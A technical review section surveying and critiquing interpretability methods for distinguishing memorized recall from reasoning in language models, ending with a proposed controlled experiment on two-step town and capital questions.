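Researchers also try to tell recall from reasoning without Hopfield theory. They rewrite questions, search training data, switch off parts of a model, or look for directions in its weights and activations that distinguish the two. Any energy measure should be compared with these methods, though most of them have weaknesses of their own.

### Changing the question

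If a model has memorized the solution to a math problem, it may give the same answer after someone changes a number in the problem. If it works the answer out, its answer should change when a number changes but stay the same when only the wording changes.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took grade-school math problems in 11 languages and either changed one number or reworded the problem. They tested three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using only problems that a model had solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing any steps. When one number was changed, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems without written steps, and to 20% with them. When the problems were reworded, it solved 81% without written steps and 99% with them.

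The 32% probably overstates memorization. The old answer was still correct for about 10% of the edited problems, and one chance match in ten attempts was enough to count. The 81% is also hard to interpret, because a model that solves a problem only occasionally might fail on the next try even with the original wording.

These tests detect memorized problems well, but are less good at detecting recall of a fact. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near-exact retrieval of text, which typically works only if the wording barely changes. But a model that has stored the capital of France can usually give it under many wordings, so robustness to rewording isn't evidence of reasoning. Changing the facts in a question doesn't separate recall from reasoning either. If a question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and "Dallas" is replaced with "Oakland", the answer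 should change to "Sacramento" whether the model first works out that Oakland is in California or has memorized the answer for each city.

### Tracing tokens to the training data

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for memorization in individual tokens of a model's written reasoning. The method takes the 20 tokens the model gave the highest probability at a given position and counts how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. The chosen token gets a high local memorization score if the more frequent tokens also have higher probabilities. Two similar scores use words from the question and from earlier in the answer.

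For example, OLMo 2 wrongly wrote that a fruit appeared 5 times in a list. The local score of "5" was 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the score based on the question was 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, so the model may have continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

Across four kinds of task, the local score was the highest of the three for 44–67% of wrong tokens. One of the scores is always the highest, so this doesn't mean that memorization caused that many errors. A better test is whether the scores can locate errors. In faulty steps, the token with the highest memorization score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token. For math word problems, the figures were 46% and 16%.

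The scores had no fixed relationship with correctness. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on familiar problems, but lower scores on unusual problems, such as binary arithmetic. The scores are also only correlations, since a model that counts correctly may still write a common phrase.

This method requires a searchable copy of the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) suggests that, without one, inferring what a model saw in training from its behavior is unreliable. The paper compared sentences known to be in OLMo 2's training data with sentences that were not, most of which differed from real ones by a single word. A test based on how well the 1-billion-parameter model predicted each sentence had an AUC of only 0.60. The test did worse on sentences with 100 to 999 copies in the data (0.57) than on those with fewer than ten (0.66).

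### A claimed split between recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate recall and reasoning circuits inside a model. They gave it 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts and compared measures such as attention entropy and the size of activations. They then switched off the components that seemed to specialize in one kind of prompt:

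| Components switched off | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate circuits would produce this pattern, and the random control strengthens the case for them. But 15% of 30 questions is only four or five questions. The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of questions for this test, so the same prompts may have served both to identify the components and to measure the damage.

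Some of the paper's claims conflict with its methods and tables. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the methods section describes only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The paper also reports that 74% of attention heads (583) have a task preference, but this includes 125 heads that it classifies as "mixed". Without those, the figure is about 58%.

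The text attributes reasoning to layers 17–27, but the table of consistently specialized layers lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning and lists layers 17, 19 and 25 for recall.

The prompts are a bigger problem. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt supplies facts, while the recall prompt requires the model to find one in its weights. The reasoning prompt is also nearly three times as long, and length alone can raise attention entropy. And the model could ignore the stated facts and recall that Paris is in Europe.

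The other reasoning prompts were linguistics puzzles, such as translating into Chickasaw, a Native American language, given a few translated sentences. These puzzles also contain the information needed to solve them. The experiment may therefore have separated using the weights from using the prompt. It doesn't show what would happen with the Dallas question, which requires combining two facts that are both stored in the weights.

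### When memorized answers depend on reasoning

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found much less separation in *Reason to Rote*. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers, which the models could learn only by memorizing. One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other was answering two-step questions about made-up people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the mentor is the bridge entity.

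The models learned the general rule first. At one stage, the addition model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabeled problems, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. Later it memorized the wrong answers while still solving almost all new problems.

Even after memorizing wrong answers to mislabeled problems, the four-layer model seemed to keep calculating the correct sums. Du and colleagues translated the vectors inside the model into output tokens. In the next-to-last layer, these vectors gave the first digit of the correct sum for about half of the mislabeled problems, and the first digit of the memorized answer for only about 10%. In the last layer, almost all gave the memorized digit.

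They also measured how much the circuits for memorized and new questions overlapped. To find each circuit, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the answer, then kept enough connections to reproduce up to 99% of the model's preference for that answer. On the two-step task, the circuits overlapped substantially, and the circuit for new questions appeared to be a subset of the one for memorized questions.

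To test whether memorization uses the same intermediate results, which overlap alone doesn't show, they erased the bridge entity. They trained linear classifiers to recognize it in the residual stream, then removed the directions that the classifiers relied on. The model became less likely to give its memorized wrong answers, but the drop was larger for correct answers to new questions. Switching off the attention heads that carried out the two steps had a similar effect. The memorized answers seem to draw on many signals, including the bridge entity, so removing one affects them less.

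In the addition model, memorization made small exceptions to an existing calculation. One neuron was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7,564, but the model had memorized 6,108, and the neuron's activation on this problem had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. When researchers restored the upper MLP layers' activations to their values from before memorization, the model lost much of what it had memorized, and its performance on new problems hardly changed. They could therefore partly separate the effects of memorization from the original calculation, even though the circuits overlap.

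The memorized wrong answers in these results depended on the bridge entity even though they didn't follow from it, so a researcher who only ablated the bridge could mistake them for the results of reasoning. Replacing the bridge with another entity is a better test, because an answer that the model computes from the bridge should change to the one that follows from the new entity.

The models were very small, and a general rule existed for the questions. No such rule gives the capital of France, so recalling it may not involve a reasoning circuit.

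### Removing rarely used directions from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove memorization from a model's weights without first listing what the model had memorized. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

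A memorized passage depends on precise weights, so its loss is sharply curved in some directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. For example, suppose only one text in 10,000 depends on a certain direction, with a curvature of 100, while every text depends on another direction, with a curvature of 1. The average curvature is 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

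To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues collected the input vectors $a$ to each weight matrix $W$ and the gradients $g$ at its output. From these they calculated the average products $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Then

$$W=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^{\top}Wv_j)\,u_iv_j^{\top}$$

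and the average curvature along the component $u_iv_j^{\top}$ is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three MLP layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

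| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Math with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Here, too, the edit did more harm on factual questions when the model had to take the facts from its weights than when it was given a source. This supports the suspicion that Fartale and colleagues' ablations separated facts taken from the weights from information taken from the prompt.

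But curvature doesn't divide tasks neatly into recall and reasoning, since arithmetic suffered even more than factual recall. In one math problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The effect on recall also depended on frequency. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company CEOs fell by 78%. Low curvature therefore seems to mean that few training texts use a direction, so curvature can make a rare calculation look like memorization or a common fact look like a general skill.

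Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, 2026) reproduced the separation in small models, using exact curvature within each layer instead of an approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, so it had to memorize the noise images. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer preserved nearly all of its accuracy on photographs, but it classified fewer than 30% of the noise images as it had in training. In the last layer, no number of directions separated accuracy on photographs from memory of the noise images.

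The result also depended on the data used to measure curvature. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the separation held across the whole model only if Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature on correctly labeled images. With the full training set, it held only in certain layers. To get the separation across a whole language model, researchers may therefore need to know in advance which examples it has memorized.

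*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports another limit. It found that curvature with respect to the input image could show that an image generator had begun to memorize, but not how often it copied a particular training image.

### A single direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the distinction in activations instead of weights. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of reasoning questions and subtracted the average for memory questions:

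$$r=\bar h_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar h_{\text{memory}}$$

In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, projecting each question's vector onto $r$ separated the two groups of questions well. GPT-4o rated a set of exam questions from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and in Llama 3 8B these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the projections.

They then added the direction to the residual stream on reasoning questions and subtracted it on memory questions, using separate validation questions to choose the strength. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on reasoning-heavy exam questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Most other gains were much smaller, and Mistral 7B's accuracy on multilingual math stayed at 12.0%. The main results compare the steered models only with the unsteered ones, so they don't show whether a random direction of the same length would also have helped.

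Their case study also has a built-in bias. They selected 184 questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and for which the projection disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0 to 21%, but accuracy could not have fallen because every original answer was wrong.

A test on math problems is more informative because a difference in topic can't explain its result. Hong and colleagues compared GSM8K with a version that uses the same templates with new numbers. Suppressing the direction lowered accuracy more on the new version than on the original, as one would expect if the models had partly memorized GSM8K.

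Topic could explain the original separation, though, because the reasoning questions included many math problems and the memory questions included a lot of trivia. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this with 200 math problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated them perfectly (AUC 1.00), but a classifier using only word frequencies, with no input from the model, reached 0.991. In an earlier comparison that didn't match lengths, prompt length alone had reached 0.994.

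Nabi then examined a version of the model that someone else had trained further on math with reinforcement learning. This version still separated the two groups perfectly, but along a different direction, with an average cosine of only 0.45 to the original one. Nabi didn't change any activations, so the study can't show whether either direction affects how the model answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) uses such a direction as a fixed guide throughout reinforcement learning. The paper includes its own analysis of the direction's stability, but Nabi's result shows that researchers need to check stability for each model.

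### Separate parts or shared machinery?

None of these experiments separates recalling one stored fact from combining two. Their evidence is strongest for separating word-for-word recitation from more general abilities. They also provide some evidence for separating the use of stored facts from the use of facts in the prompt.

Circuits can also be partly shared. In the sets of heads that Zheng and Shi found for distracting context, only the core was shared. Other heads were specific to a family of relations or to a single relation. A researcher who looked at only one of these groups would miss either the sharing or the specialization.

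Overlap can also reflect components that almost any task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it studied. One of them behaved as an attention sink. The overlap in *Reason to Rote* may include such components, so the experiments in which Du and colleagues erased the bridge entity are better evidence of a shared computation.

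The amount of overlap also depends on the model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B used its components for making judgments far more than Qwen2.5-7B did when checking factual claims. A clear separation in one Qwen model may therefore not hold for other model families.

Selective damage is also hard to interpret when a component performs several functions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found many heads that perform more than one part of a deduction, such as selecting both a premise and a rule. Removing such a head would disrupt several steps at once.

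Components that are active during a task may not be the ones the task depends on. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons both by how well their activity predicted the answer and by how much damage removing them caused. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

Removing any component can do general damage, so experiments must also remove random components for comparison. In *CARAT* (2026), which studies language models for materials science, switching off five heads chosen in advance reduced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, while switching off five random heads reduced it by up to 2.9 points. The paper therefore calls the five heads a candidate circuit and does not claim to have located the mechanism.

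### Designing a sound test

The earlier proposal, which trains two copies of a small model on two-step questions about different groups of towns, already covers matched questions and known training exposure. To avoid the problem with Fartale and colleagues' prompts, the experiment should also vary the number of facts and their source independently:

| | Facts in the weights | Facts in the prompt |
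|---|---|---|
| One fact needed | Ask for a town's state | State the fact, then ask for the town's state |
| Two facts needed | Ask for the capital of a town's state | State both facts, then ask for the capital of the town's state |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of where the facts come from, and comparing the rows shows the effect of having to combine them. Neutral filler text can make the prompts equally long.

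The held-out questions should combine facts that the model has practiced in other combinations. Otherwise, the model may fail to connect them, as in the experiments with isolated facts, and the researchers would have few correct answers to study.

Whether an answer counts as recall or composition should depend on an intervention on that particular question. GPT-4o's opinion or the name of a benchmark is not enough. With real names for readability, the researchers would replace the model's representation of Texas with one of California and look at the answer:

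| Answer after the replacement | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Sacramento | The answer follows from the intermediate result |
| Austin | Consistent with recall, if the same replacement works on held-out questions |
| Something else | The replacement damaged the computation, or the answer depends on the state without following from it |

The condition for "Austin" guards against looking for Texas in the wrong place. Suppose replacing Texas at a certain layer and position changes the answer to "Sacramento" in the copy that never trained on the question, but not in the copy that did. The first result shows the replacement can work, so the second is much better evidence of recall. It isn't conclusive, because the two copies may store the state in different places. Repeating the experiment with several pairs of copies and at other layers and positions would reduce this risk.

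The researchers should also record how the probabilities of both capitals change, not just which capital is most likely. A model that uses both a memorized answer and two-step reasoning may keep answering "Austin" even when "Sacramento" has become much more likely than before.

Researchers can then test whether any internal measure predicts these outcomes. The baselines should include answer probability, attention entropy, prompt length and word frequencies. An energy or margin has to improve on all of these combined, for towns not used to fit the predictor. Any ablation needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers.

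The test also needs enough questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 30 questions, but only 1.3 with 1,000.

Researchers usually can't rule out that an existing language model has seen a given two-step question in some form. Even if they can search its training data, an exact search may miss a paraphrase or a translation. As a practical compromise, they can teach invented facts to two copies of an open model through additional training, then run the same test on those facts.
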